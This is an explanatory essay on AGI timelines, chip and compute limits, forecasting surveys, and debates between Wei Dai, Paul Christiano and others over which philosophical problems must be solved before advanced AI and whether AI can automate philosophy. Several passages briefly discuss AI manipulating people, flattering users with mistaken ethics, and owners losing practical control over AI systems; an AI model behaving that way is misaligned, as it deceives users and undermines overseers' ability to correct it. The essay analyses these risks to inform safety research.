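A new employee often contributes little in the first week and becomes valuable by learning how the workplace operates. Today's models learn mainly while their developers train them. Afterwards they can read notes about earlier work, but a year on the job doesn't improve them as it would a person. Patel's median estimate for when AI will have overcome this weakness is 2032.

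Ord thinks the need for experience could delay the effects of AI even after it becomes superintelligent. He told Wiblin (2026) to imagine the brightest graduate who ever lived. Employers would compete to hire this person for an entry-level job, but nobody would make them head of Apple, because some of what a chief executive knows comes only from living through events such as a recession. He guesses that going from great intelligence to senior-level performance could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

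AI has some ways to shorten the time it takes to gain job experience. Thousands of copies could work in different offices and pool what they learn, developers could train models on workplace records, and simulations could replace some experience. Ord accepts this, but points out that no number of copies can learn from events that haven't happened yet. His argument is strongest for jobs that depend on trust and judgment built up over years, and weaker for AI research, where many experiments produce results within days.

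In 2025, many people expected AI agents to remain unreliable for years because they couldn't learn from experience, but agents became useful that winter. As far as Wiblin can tell, there had been no progress on such learning, and agents improved because larger models and more training made each step less likely to fail. The inability to learn from experience may therefore not have been a barrier to useful AI, though it could still be one to AI that replaces experienced staff.

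### Chips, power and money

Besiroglu told Patel that AI had gained roughly one major new ability for each thousandfold increase in the computing power used to train the largest models. He gave the examples of games, then language, then reasoning and code. He thought this computing power could grow another 1,000 to 10,000 times before chips, power plants and data centres took up a sizable share of world output. That leaves room for about one more major ability at the old rate. If full automation needs several, such as acting independently for long periods and understanding video as well as people do, the last of them would come much more slowly.

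How many abilities are missing depends on how one divides them up, so this is a very rough guide. The limits on supply are more concrete. Wiblin reports that the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20 percent a year. AI companies have been able to grow much faster than this partly by taking chips that would have gone into phones, games and other computers. Suppose AI now uses a fifth of all chip production, its use doubles each year, and total production grows by 20 percent. AI would then need the entire supply in a little over three years, after which its use could grow by only 20 percent a year. (The starting share and the doubling are invented.)

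Wiblin expects AI to be using a huge fraction of chip and memory production by 2030, and thinks progress could reasonably slow after that. Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and computing power. Money could also run short. AI companies and their suppliers are investing about $600 billion in 2026, and Wiblin estimates that they need similar revenue each year to earn a good return. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for a combined total of just over $200 billion a year by December.

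For now, shortages mostly reflect high demand for AI. The price of renting an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022 rose by half in the first part of this year, even though much better chips are available. Better software could also partly make up for slower growth in hardware.

If growth in computing power slows around 2030, the chance of AGI in each later year should fall. Someone who accepts this can believe both that AGI may come very soon and that the wait could be long if it doesn't.

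### LeCun and Marcus

In September 2026, the French business magazine Alliancy quoted Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, as calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that AI needs a "world model" to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions and plan accordingly, and that it can't get this mainly from text. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable in situations unlike their training data and need a separate system for reasoning with explicit rules. According to the Spanish newspaper Expansión, he disputed in September that OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI.

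Even if Marcus is right about Astra, AGI may not be far off. LeCun's claim concerns one kind of AI, so its effect on timelines depends on how soon someone makes another kind work. Wiblin points out that the missing world model was also one of the reasons people gave in 2025 for doubting that agents would soon be useful. But his own reasons for thinking that AGI could take until the mid-2030s or longer include AI's lack of a deep understanding of the world and its poor learning from small amounts of data.

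### Forecasts with later dates

Large groups tend to give later dates than the people who write most about AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports forecasts for a demanding definition of AGI from a panel of experts and a group of forecasters with excellent records. In 2023, AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers two differently worded questions. Metaculus has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger kind of general AI, and its medians below are from July 2026.

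| Group | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, AI researchers | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
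| AI Impacts, AI researchers | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a conversation test, a language-understanding test and a school maths exam, and learns an old video game | 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a harder conversation test and tests of knowledge and coding, and can assemble a model car | 2032 |

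The Institute's experts are less optimistic than their median date of 2050 suggests. That date assumes AGI will exist before 2100, which they give only an 80 percent chance. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

The AI researchers' answers about tasks and about jobs differ by 69 years, although machines that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably fill every occupation. Questions about tasks may make people think of different obstacles than questions about jobs do. Whatever the reason for the gap, a single date from this survey is weak evidence.

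These groups have also tended to underestimate AI progress. The Institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is doing so substantially. Anyone who uses the 2050 date should therefore probably move it earlier, although AI could do better than expected on tests and still take decades to match professionals in every occupation. Ord reports that the researchers' timelines shortened by about 30 percent between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, and that within a five-year period the average wait predicted on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five.

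### Why a range is better than a date

Ord concludes that nearly everyone should have "broad timelines", with substantial probability on both early and late dates, because well-informed people with different expertise have argued about this for years without agreeing. You could only be confident in a narrow range if you thought the people who disagree with you were very unlikely to see the matter more clearly than you do, and he thinks that between equals, the other person does about half the time. Most of the forecasters are also very uncertain, so a mixture of their views is even more uncertain.

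Forecasters with the same median can disagree widely about the chances of very short and very long timelines. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and he gives it about a 20 percent chance of arriving within five years and a 10 percent chance of taking more than a century. A second forecaster might also say 2038 but be 80 percent sure that it will take between 8 and 18 years. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the second forecaster gives transformative AI about a 0.3 percent chance of arriving within five years and considers a wait of more than a century practically impossible.

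Unlike the second forecaster, Ord can't safely ignore the next five years. He compares this to living near a volcano that experts think might erupt within a year or might not erupt for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan now, and it should also start on earthworks that will take years to finish. Planning only for the convenient date would be a mistake, even if some experts find that date credible.

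Ord believes governments give too little attention to an early arrival of advanced AI, while people who work on AI risk may give too little to a late one. By 2035 the leading companies, governments and public mood could all be different, so plans designed around today's could fail. Slow projects can still be worth starting. If a book needs five years to have an effect, a 20 percent chance that it comes too late reduces its expected value by only a fifth. Work on early arrival has the advantage that fewer people are doing it now than will be later, so Ord recommends that different people prepare for different dates.

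Ord's argument supports a wide range of dates, but it doesn't show how much probability belongs at each end. METR's report on Anthropic came out after Ord gave his numbers, and it is a reason to move some probability towards the next few years. Disagreement should widen a forecast only to the extent that the people who disagree are equally well informed. If one side has repeatedly expected less progress than happened, its dates should count for less, though a few years of faster progress than expected can't rule out a slowdown.

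## Must philosophical problems be solved before advanced AI arrives?

AGI could arrive within a few years or take decades, so it matters which philosophical questions people must answer first. Wei Dai thinks that a good long-term future requires right answers to many hard questions, and that every way of getting them has a serious weakness. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2013 that nobody had shown that people must settle any particular question before AGI. They disagree mainly about whether postponing the questions is safe.

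### Dai's routes to a good future

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai lists the ways he sees for people to get the philosophy right, assuming everything else about AI goes well.

| Route | Philosophy that people must do first | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Build the answers into the AI | All the important problems | Before they build it |
| Build in a method for finding answers | Metaphilosophy | Before they build it |
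| Have the AI learn philosophy from people, or consult simulated people | Enough to choose good teachers and check the results | Before the AI acts on its own judgment |
| Stop technological progress after AGI and reflect for as long as it takes | Enough to reflect without going astray | Before they colonise space |
| Build AI that its users can always correct, and let those who care about philosophy work on it | Enough to avoid irreversible mistakes | Before users make large, permanent choices |

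Dai had already described the first three in *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013). Anyone who builds in the answers has to anticipate every philosophical problem the AI might face until the end of the universe. Dai could name a few, such as how to treat agents that can be copied, and what an AI should do if it discovers that its basic picture of the world is wrong, but he worried about the ones he couldn't name. Even for known problems, builders who were 99 percent sure of each of 100 independent answers would have only a 37 percent chance of getting them all right.

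A method would also cover problems that nobody has foreseen. Dai thought this might be the most promising of the three approaches, but he saw no progress on it and no clear hint of how to proceed.

If the AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, its builders don't need to understand that reasoning, but they will find it hard to test or repair if they don't. Dai added that the designs people were proposing in 2013 seemed to need superhuman abilities before they could do any philosophy, so nobody could test them safely, and they might cause a disaster before they became wise. Language models have weakened this last objection, because they learn to imitate philosophical argument long before they are superhuman. It is still hard to tell whether such a model reasons well about new questions or only sounds as if it does.

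A long reflection needs no answers in advance, but nearly everyone would have to pause while it lasted. Dai thinks people would probably need at least a hundred years, which he considers strategically much the same as needing thousands or millions. They would also have to keep thinking well throughout. His *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists several ways they might fail. For example, AI could manipulate people, even unintentionally, and power over space colonies or vast virtual worlds could corrupt whoever held it.

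If users can correct their AI, a worldwide halt is not necessary. But users might ask for something terrible before they understand why it is terrible, and careful users would have to keep their share of power and resources until they had finished thinking.

Dai accepts that the future could go well without any of this, for example if every sufficiently intelligent being naturally becomes philosophical. But he sees no way to be confident of that in advance.

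### Two decisions that may not wait

A question has an early deadline if an AI, or the people in charge of it, will have to act on an answer before they have had time to find a good one. A bargaining problem on Dai's list might have such a deadline. Suppose two powerful AIs are dividing up resources, and one offers the other a bet on a remote digit of π that neither has calculated. The second AI gives up one unit if the digit is odd and receives three if it is even. If the second AI treats odd and even as equally likely, its expected gain is one unit (0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1).

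But the digit is already either odd or even. If the second AI calculates it first and finds that it is odd, it will want to refuse. If it accepts first and then finds that the digit is odd, it will have to decide whether to honour a deal whose good outcome was never possible. It can't postpone deciding how long to think before committing, because further thinking is one of the options.

A commenter on Dai's list thought AIs could probably get around such problems. They could calculate the millionth digit. A digit like the 10^43rd would take an enormous amount of computing, so they could leave the disputed resources alone until someone had calculated it. If nobody ever could, they could treat both results as equally likely and split the resources. These deals seem reasonable, but an AI would accept them only if it already had compatible views about how to bet on mathematical facts.

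The other case concerns AI systems that may be conscious. Suppose a company runs a million copies of such a system and has to decide whether it may delete them, retrain them or put them through distressing tests. It may have to decide long before anyone solves the hard problem of consciousness. If it carries on as before while philosophers debate, it is acting as though the copies don't matter.

When a precaution is easy, people can take it without first solving the philosophical problem. If a small change to a test would prevent possible suffering, a company can make it without knowing whether the system suffers. Caution is harder when the interests of AIs and people conflict. If every copy of an AI had a vote, anyone who could make ten billion copies would win a worldwide election. But if copies didn't count at all, there would be no objection to what Dai calls "private hell simulations",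 in which someone creates minds in order to make them suffer.

The company can revise its rules later, but that won't help the copies it has already harmed. An AI that has made a binding commitment may be unable to reverse it. In both cases, the deadline is for finding an answer good enough to act on, which could happen long before experts agree.

### Christiano's objection

In the discussion of *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, Christiano asked Dai for his strongest example of a hard philosophical problem that people must resolve before human-level AGI arrives. He wanted a problem for which feedback is impossible, and an argument that it really had to come first. He doubted that there was one, for these reasons:

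1. People can try to build AI that pursues what they would have wanted if they had thought longer. This includes AI that leaves its owners in control, so that they can make further choices or move to a better design later.
2. They would still have to decide what counts as thinking longer in the right way. But they face that question with or without AI, since they already accept some process of reflection whenever they change their minds.
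3. The builders' remaining questions are mostly empirical, though hard to test. For example, if people did think longer, would they agree that the AI had basically followed their wishes?
4. Progress on metaethics or decision theory would help people understand their goals, but there are plausible ways to build AGI safely without finishing either.

He also argued, more generally, that there are usually many ways to reach a goal, so it is unlikely that all of them require the same impossible step unless there is a strong reason to think so. He thought history supported this, since many things have turned out to be possible.

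Suppose there are five promising designs for AGI, and each has an 80 percent chance of requiring a solution to some hard philosophical problem. If these chances are independent, the chance that all five require one is about 33 percent (0.8^5). If the designs all depend on the same difficulty, that chance could still be 80 percent. Dai therefore needs a reason to think that the designs share a difficulty, not just a list of problems with individual designs.

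Christiano's objection is strong against the claim that people must answer all the great philosophical questions before advanced AI arrives. People run courts without agreeing on what justice is, and they could probably run an AI project without agreeing on metaethics. Christiano objected to Dai's confidence but granted that Dai might have found an unusually challenging problem, and he did not claim to have shown that every question can wait.

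### What does it mean to stay in control?

Dai answered that he couldn't single out one problem because the answer depends on the AI's design. He thought several designs were possible, each with its own hard philosophical problems. For Christiano's proposal, one is defining "thinking longer" or "remaining in control", since an AGI will inevitably affect which options people have and which they choose. For example, if an AI assistant writes all of a minister's briefings, she still makes every final decision, but the assistant determines which possibilities she hears about, so it isn't obvious how much control she has.

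Christiano replied that people don't need a formal definition of something to achieve it. That is true of many things. Doctors, for example, improve people's health without being able to define health exactly. But patients usually notice when treatment makes them worse. People whose values an AI has gradually changed may be happy with the result, so they can't rely on noticing the mistake.

Dai was also less hopeful about questions that are empirical but hard to test, such as finding all the security holes in a program, which people do badly. He thought AI made a difference even to questions that people would face anyway, because they would have much more time to answer them if nobody were trying to build AGI.

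Years later, a reader of Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) raised an objection similar to Christiano's. The reader thought people could deal with most of Dai's philosophical problems after building AGI, as long as the AGI accepted correction, and asked which ones couldn't wait. Dai pointed to his comment on *Reminder: Morality is unsolved*, where he names metaethics and metaphilosophy as the central problems. He worries that people think he mainly means more technical problems, such as decision theory. Researchers can largely see what a solution to those would look like, so it is more reasonable to hope that AI will help with them.

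This makes Dai's position easier to defend because it reduces a long list of urgent problems to two. Those two are also the hardest to hand to an AI, since people would need some grasp of them to judge its answers.

The reader thought one major drawback of AI that accepts correction was that someone has to decide when to correct it. Even if philosophers found the right answers and put them into the AI, public pressure could force them to replace those answers with wrong ones. The reader suggested appointing 20 separate groups of philosophers, later choosing one at random, and acting on its conclusions only after 30 years, so that the members would have little to gain from dishonesty. Another commenter replied that this replaces one problem with another, because people would then need to be sure they could trust whatever system controls the AI.

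### Competition from less careful developers

Dai's other main reply to Christiano was that some developers won't want to wait, either because they care mostly about the near future or because they think their values are simple and easy to give to an AI. They will use each new advance at once, while careful developers stop to work out how to control it. Much of that work can't begin early, because it depends on how the new AI works. Since AI is easy to copy, the careful developers could lose a large part of the economy after even a short delay.

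To illustrate with invented growth rates, suppose both groups start with equal resources, which double every year for the careless group and every 18 months for the careful one. After ten years the careful group will have only about 9 percent of the total. Its members might still have everything they started with and fully control their own AI, but they would have little influence over the future. Dai concluded that only a singleton, a single power able to stop everyone else, could prevent this.

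Christiano agreed that a singleton combined with slow progress would reduce the risk. But he said this was true of any dangerous technology, and that people could have made the same argument about biology, physics or early explosives. He thought the argument was far from showing that nothing else would work.

The two also differed over how far starting safety work sooner could make up for AI arriving sooner. Christiano said he would tentatively welcome a change that brought serious safety work forward by twice as much as AI. For example, if safety work began two years sooner and AI came one year sooner, there would be one more year of safety work before AI arrived. He would consider a ratio of ten to one a clear win. He took Dai to think that no ratio would be good enough. Dai asked him to describe how people who share their values could keep a large part of the future just by starting safety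 work sooner.

I think competition is Dai's best reason for an early deadline, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to solve metaethics. Even a complete solution would not stop careless developers unless it convinced them or helped careful ones move faster. Careful developers first need a way to prevent the race or keep up with it. Philosophy becomes urgent in this argument because others may make the decisions before careful people have finished thinking.

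Christiano himself described a related difficulty in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. He imagined that people had handed much of their work to AI systems that weren't doing what they wanted. If nothing else was nearly as efficient, people might have no good way to opt out, and taking the work back would be a very hard coordination problem. Owners could then have the formal right to make further choices but no practical way to use it.

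### Philosophy with a deadline

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) offers a way to decide which questions to work on first. Bostrom treats a discovery as moving information from a later date to an earlier one, so its value is that of having the information sooner, which can be much smaller than the value of the information itself. A colleague of his likes to say that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of doing something important and didn't. Bostrom finds this harsh but partly true, because someone else might soon have solved the same problem.

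He applies this to philosophy. A superintelligence, meaning an AI much cleverer than any person, would answer fundamental questions better than today's philosophers, and so would people with moderately enhanced intelligence. Philosophers who want answers might therefore do best to set some of the eternal questions aside for now and help make sure that humanity has more capable successors who can answer them. He calls this "philosophy with a deadline".

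Suppose people will choose between two AI designs in 2035 and need the answer to a question to do so, but are on course to find it only in 2040. Finding it in 2034 could determine their choice, while 2036 would be too late. If nothing depends on the question, finding the answer in 2034 only means knowing it six years earlier. That may be worth something, and Bostrom grants that people might have reason to study the fundamental nature of reality for its own sake, but it isn't urgent.

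Bostrom's argument is most convincing for the questions on which people make the slowest progress. If philosophers have roughly a 9 percent chance of settling what makes an act right by 2046, postponing the question for a few years loses little, provided that successors who are better at philosophy arrive. The argument also depends on what those successors are like. Bostrom thinks builders should aim for a reliable design instead of a perfect one, because an imperfect superintelligence with sound fundamentals would gradually repair itself. Dai could accept this and add that the ability to reason well about philosophy is one of the fundamentals, since an AI without it might keep making changes that it wrongly took for repairs.

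People can't leave the decision about when to build AI to their successors. Bostrom distinguishes two ways of judging it. One considers only the interests of people who already exist or will exist whatever is decided. The other gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live. The first view gives more reason to hurry, because a long delay means that many people alive today will die before they can benefit from AI. On the second view, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could justify a long wait. Anyone who sets the pace of AI development is acting on some view of whose interests count, even if they haven't thought about it.

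A participant in *Superintelligence 29*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, disagreed completely with leaving questions for later. This reader thought an ideal world ruler would slow down all of science until philosophy caught up, because the hardest problems Bostrom raises are about what people should value. Bostrom would agree that some questions about value need answers early. But the reader gave no reason why all of philosophy has to catch up, and most of science has little to do with the risk from AI.

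### Answers that only have to work here

Some of Dai's readers think the problem looks harder than it is because he wants solutions that hold in every possible case. Many philosophical problems may have no general solution, but an answer suited to our universe and circumstances could be good enough. In computer science, for example, no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop, but engineers can prove that many particular programs will. Similarly, two AIs that can inspect each other's workings might not need a general theory of bargaining. The commenter who discussed the digits of π expected such AIs to learn all about each other's goals and commitments.

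One of these readers also thinks that many of the puzzles can wait, because they involve AI with almost unlimited abilities. Such an AI could work on the puzzles itself, if people have made it trustworthy. The same reader thinks getting 80 or 90 percent of the value of the best possible future would be much easier than getting all of it.

Compromise could provide much of that value without a philosophical solution. Suppose one group wants to fill distant galaxies with happy minds, and another cares mostly about leaving nature on Earth alone. Each could get nearly everything it wants by giving up what it cares little about, without having to show that the other was wrong.

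However, these percentages depend on what people are missing. Dai thinks humanity might be able to influence universes vastly larger than our own. If it can, a future that seems 90 percent as good as possible might achieve only a tiny fraction of what it could have. Dai accepts that such influence may be impossible or not worth having, in which case people would lose nothing by leaving that question unanswered. His position makes the most sense for someone who wants to avoid a small chance of an enormous loss, and much less sense for someone who would be content with a pretty good future.

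Another reader objected to narrowing the problem too soon, because people study metaphilosophy partly to find out whether their ways of judging a plan are badly wrong, and they can't find that out by working only on problems that already look manageable. This reader recommended that most people work on problems where progress seems likely, and that at least a few prepare for the possibility that everyone has misunderstood the situation. That seems sensible even if one thinks Dai is probably wrong.

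### Problems that decision-makers don't notice

In November 2025, Dai gave a new reason to worry that people will build AGI before they have done enough philosophy. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, he calls a problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers can understand it and are therefore unlikely to release an AI, or allow its release, until it is solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may go ahead with a release without solving it. He says the distinction is a matter of degree.

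He had the idea one morning while wondering why he felt bad about Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic, even though he had often said he wanted more philosophers to work on AI safety. He realised he wanted them to work on the illegible problems.

Dai argues that solving legible problems can do harm, because leaders then feel safe to go ahead sooner. Suppose researchers will solve the legible problems by 2032 and the illegible ones by 2036, and leaders will release AGI as soon as they see no unsolved problems. AGI will then arrive four years too early, or six years too early if extra work solves the legible problems by 2030. But leaders will wait until 2036 if someone gets them to understand the illegible problems. He therefore considers making an illegible problem legible almost as good as solving it.

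Philosophical problems are especially likely to be illegible. When a program crashes, everyone can see that something is wrong, but an AI with a mistaken view of ethics might work very well for years. The mistake could even make the AI more popular, if it led the AI to tell users what they wanted to hear.

The main objection is that leaders may not wait for solutions even to problems they understand. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident, in which the company's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts. This shows that an obvious failure doesn't always deter a customer, but it is weak evidence of what leaders would do if they faced a clear risk of catastrophe.

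Let *h* be the chance that leaders would wait until the legible problems were solved. If they wouldn't have waited, solving those problems sooner brings a benefit *B*, because the AI they release will be safer. If they would have waited, it does harm *C*, because people have less time for the illegible problems. The work is worthwhile when (1 − *h*) × *B* is greater than *h* × *C*. This means *h* must be below 50 percent if *B* and *C* are equal, and below 25 percent if *C* is three times *B*. Dai's argument therefore depends on leaders being fairly careful about the dangers they can see.

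Commenters also objected that important problems may tend to be the legible ones, in which case Dai's advice would draw scarce researchers away from urgent work. They added that solving part of a problem can be a good way to make the rest of it legible. Dai considers another objection, based on Christiano's views, that researchers may have to solve some legible problems before they can make progress on harder ones. For example, learning to make today's models behave well might teach them how to control much more capable AI. Dai would ask whether some less legible problems would still be safer and more valuable to work on.

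Several people asked for examples, and Dai published his list of problems a few days later. Seeing them all together, he felt some hopelessness about explaining them to everyone who matters. He thought it might be more effective to convince leaders that there are probably important problems that neither they nor their advisers can see. But leaders who accepted this would still need a way to decide when they had waited long enough.

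## Could AI itself speed up philosophy?

If AI could do philosophy well, people could build it before settling hard philosophical questions, then use it to help answer them. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog argues that this is a realistic hope. Wei Dai thinks automating philosophy is among the hardest problems in AI safety. They disagree mostly about whether anyone can train or test an AI on questions whose answers nobody can check.

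### Reasons to expect a speed-up

Philosophers seldom need experiments, so a million AI philosophers could start at once and work around the clock. A million brilliant AI chemists developing a drug would still have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover. The AI philosophers could also spend some of their time inventing better ways to train AI philosophers, so the lack of a reliable training method today doesn't mean there will never be one.

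Bentham's Bulldog also argues from the human case. People seem to know many things that no observation could confirm, such as that the universe is billions of years old and didn't appear five minutes ago looking old. Our ancestors had more children if they reasoned well, and some philosophical knowledge came as a by-product, even though being right about Newcomb's problem, for example, didn't itself help anyone have more children. AI developers who aim for such knowledge directly should be able to do better.

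One objection is that people may know moral truths only because those truths depend on what people would value. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this can't explain knowledge about the nature of time or the existence of God, and that an AI could learn facts about human values more easily than other philosophical facts. Another worry is that an AI might have to feel pain to understand why pain is bad. But models trained on human writing already output the judgment that pointless suffering is bad, and if consciousness turned out to be necessary, developers could try to build conscious AI.

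The human case supports a weaker conclusion than his. On the eight big questions in the PhilPapers surveys, the leading answer averaged about 55 percent support in 2020. Even if the leading answer were always right, nearly half of philosophers would have missed it despite having the same evolved abilities. AI with similar abilities and far more time might only reproduce the disagreement on a larger scale.

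Philosophy may also need more contact with the world than it seems to. A reader of Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular feedback from reality. The reader said that building a company had cleared up more of their confusions than spending the same time reading and thinking could have. Dai asked which philosophical questions this approach would clarify and who had used it successfully. The reader mentioned practical decisions and personal values, which are quite different from abstract problems like Newcomb's problem. But if the reader is right, AI philosophers would also have to wait for the results of slow projects.

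### What would training reward?

When developers train AI on mathematics, a program can often check the answer, which helps explain why AI has improved so quickly at it. In philosophy, someone has to judge the answer, and they may reward an argument that is persuasive but unsound.

Suppose a judge's score is the sum of an argument's quality and its superficial appeal, and the two are unrelated. If they vary equally, an argument that scores two points above average will typically be one point above average in quality. If appeal has three times the spread of quality, an argument with the same score will typically be only 0.2 points above average in quality, because quality accounts for a tenth of the variance in scores (1/(1 + 9)). Training that makes a model more eloquent without making it wiser would therefore make a high score weaker evidence of quality.

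Developers can't avoid this by hiring many non-specialist raters. According to *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, AI can write philosophy that convinces non-specialists, but professionals notice differences from expert work. Some people think it is dangerous to train AI for philosophy at all, because the training could make AI better at persuading people of false positions.

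Joe Carlsmith thinks philosophy may be harder to evaluate than other research that lacks experiments. Nobody can grade a forecast about 2036 yet, but developers can test a model on shorter-term forecasts or on older ones whose outcomes are known. Ethics has no equivalent test. Carlsmith points out that seeing moral opinion change and settle doesn't show whether the settled opinion is right.

Some philosophical work has results that people can check. Moral philosophers sometimes prove that no theory can satisfy every principle in a set of attractive ones, and AI could look for such proofs. People would still have to decide which principle to give up. If formal work made up a quarter of the effort on a question, an AI that did that work instantly would make the whole project only a third faster.

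### Is philosophy different from science?

Timothy Williamson regards philosophy as one more science. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a forum post from April 2026, gives two reasons why, if he is right, AI able to automate the other sciences could automate philosophy too. Philosophy's methods would overlap heavily with those of the other sciences, so an AI that could do one kind of research should be able to do the other. Philosophy would also progress through small contributions from thousands of people, as Williamson thinks it does, so many copies of an AI could work on separate pieces at once.

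Dai replies that science has a formal ideal, Solomonoff induction, and that philosophy has nothing like it. Solomonoff induction predicts the next observation by combining the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the observations so far. A program's weight halves with each extra bit of length, so simpler explanations count for more.

No computer can carry out the full calculation, and Dai considers the ideal far from perfect. But he thinks it reflects a real understanding of how science works, as logic and set theory do for mathematics. He believes this understanding helps people make progress in those fields and build AI that is good at them. He would find it suspicious if the same AI methods worked equally well for philosophy. The post's author thinks Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson, but is not confident.

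The lack of a formal ideal may matter less than Dai believes. Mathematicians made progress for two thousand years before modern formal logic, and companies don't train language models with Solomonoff induction. Checkable answers seem to matter more. Williamson's case is harder to make on this point, because a wrong theory of right action may never lead to a wrong prediction.

Someone asked Dai whether people who are good at science are really so different from people who are good at philosophy, since he is good at both cryptography and philosophy. Dai answered that many people are much better than he is at technical work but much worse at philosophy, or not interested in it. He concluded that philosophy must take something besides intelligence and careful thinking, perhaps good intuitions, though he had little idea how to analyse this further. People who never practise philosophy would be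 bad at it anyway, so his observation is weak evidence that it requires a separate ability.

The gap may also depend on how philosophers work. *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better* (2025), the abstract of a talk critical of Williamson, says he wants philosophers to put precision before profundity, build formal models that make testable predictions, and accept constraints from other disciplines. Philosophy in this style should be the easiest kind to automate. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* treats the lack of a formal definition of philosophy as the main obstacle to automating it, and offers a tentative one. But no program can check whether a formal model of, say, fairness captures what people care about, so someone would still have to judge that.

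### Is judging an argument easier than finding one?

People can often recognise work that is better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, whose work is much easier to recognise as excellent than to match. If this is true in general, people could supervise AI philosophers more capable than themselves.

In an online discussion of Williamson's view, one commenter expected people to follow much of what AI philosophers discover, because verifying an answer should be far easier than coming up with it. Another commenter disagreed, citing chess, where checking that a move is the best one is no easier than finding it, and the time needed for either grows exponentially with the size of the board. Philosophy could be similar, if a good argument is one with a reply to every objection, a further reply to every objection to that reply, and so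 on.

The optimist answered that "I have tried all the alternatives" isn't useful knowledge because nobody can generalise from it. The optimist then asked for an example of something people know that was as hard to verify as to discover. This is a fair challenge, but a lack of examples may only show that people have so far learned the things they could verify.

Chess is also easier to judge than philosophy. A weak player who can't evaluate a grandmaster's move can still see who wins the game. Philosophy has no such outcome, so judges have to evaluate the arguments themselves.

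Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, 2025) think people can judge arguments reasonably well even when they can't judge conclusions. For example, nobody can prove or disprove utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. But if someone defends it only for finite populations, people on both sides can see that an objection about infinite amounts of well-being is nearly irrelevant. Developers could therefore reward good arguments without knowing the right answer. It is less certain that better arguments will lead to the right answer, because philosophers have been improving their arguments for a long time without reaching agreement.

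### A ladder of AI judges

One of the proposals in Bentham's Bulldog's essay depends on judges being able to recognise work above their own level:

1. Philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, without regard to whether they reach the philosophers' own conclusions.
2. Developers use the grades to improve the AIs until they are somewhat better than most philosophers.
3. Those AIs grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.
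4. Developers do this with several different AIs and trust the answers on which they converge.

The ladder fails if judges at some level can no longer recognise better work. Bentham's Bulldog would find it a bit surprising if this ability suddenly disappeared, but a gradual loss would also be a problem. If each generation keeps 90 percent of the previous one's ability to tell good philosophy from merely impressive philosophy, about 35 percent will be left after ten generations.

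He gave an interview to Forethought in 2026 under his real name, Matthew Adelstein. The interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that having AIs judge other AIs would work as well as it needs to. They also discussed whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, and whether rejecting moral conclusions that look weird to humans could lock in something mediocre. People who applied that test in 1700 might well have rejected some moral views that most people now accept.

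*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) provides some evidence about the first step. One copy of a language model looked for counterexamples to a definition while another repaired the definition, and this was repeated thousands of times across 20 concepts. Human experts rejected many of the counterexamples, and an AI judge accepted about twice as many as they did. With more rounds, the definitions became longer but not more accurate. The AI and human judgments were moderately consistent, so the AI judge was of some use, but it was too lenient, and a ladder would pass that leniency on to the next generation.

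Another danger is that philosophical skill might not lead to a single answer. An ideal follower of Kant, who bases ethics on duty, might reason just as well as an ideal utilitarian. Bentham's Bulldog thinks enough skill might reveal which of them is right, as enough knowledge of biology reveals that evolution is true. But biologists also had evidence from fossils, breeding experiments and, later, DNA.

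Agreement between AIs would be good evidence only if they reached their conclusions independently. In tests in 2025, every leading model chose one box in Newcomb's problem, although more philosophers choose two than one. Perhaps the models are right, but they learn from much of the same text, and some companies may train their models on the output of other companies' models. If the models agree for these reasons, ten of them may provide little more evidence than one.

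### Choosing a method by its record

Bentham's Bulldog considers a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman arguably the most promising:

1. Developers build many highly capable AIs that follow different rules for forming beliefs. Some trust intuitions more than others do, for example, or give more weight to simplicity.
2. They test all of them on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, science and forecasting.
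3. They put philosophical questions to the AIs that did best, and believe the answers.

People would judge an AI by its record, much as someone who knows nothing about engines might choose a mechanic. They would no longer have to judge philosophical arguments, so an AI could not win them over by being persuasive.

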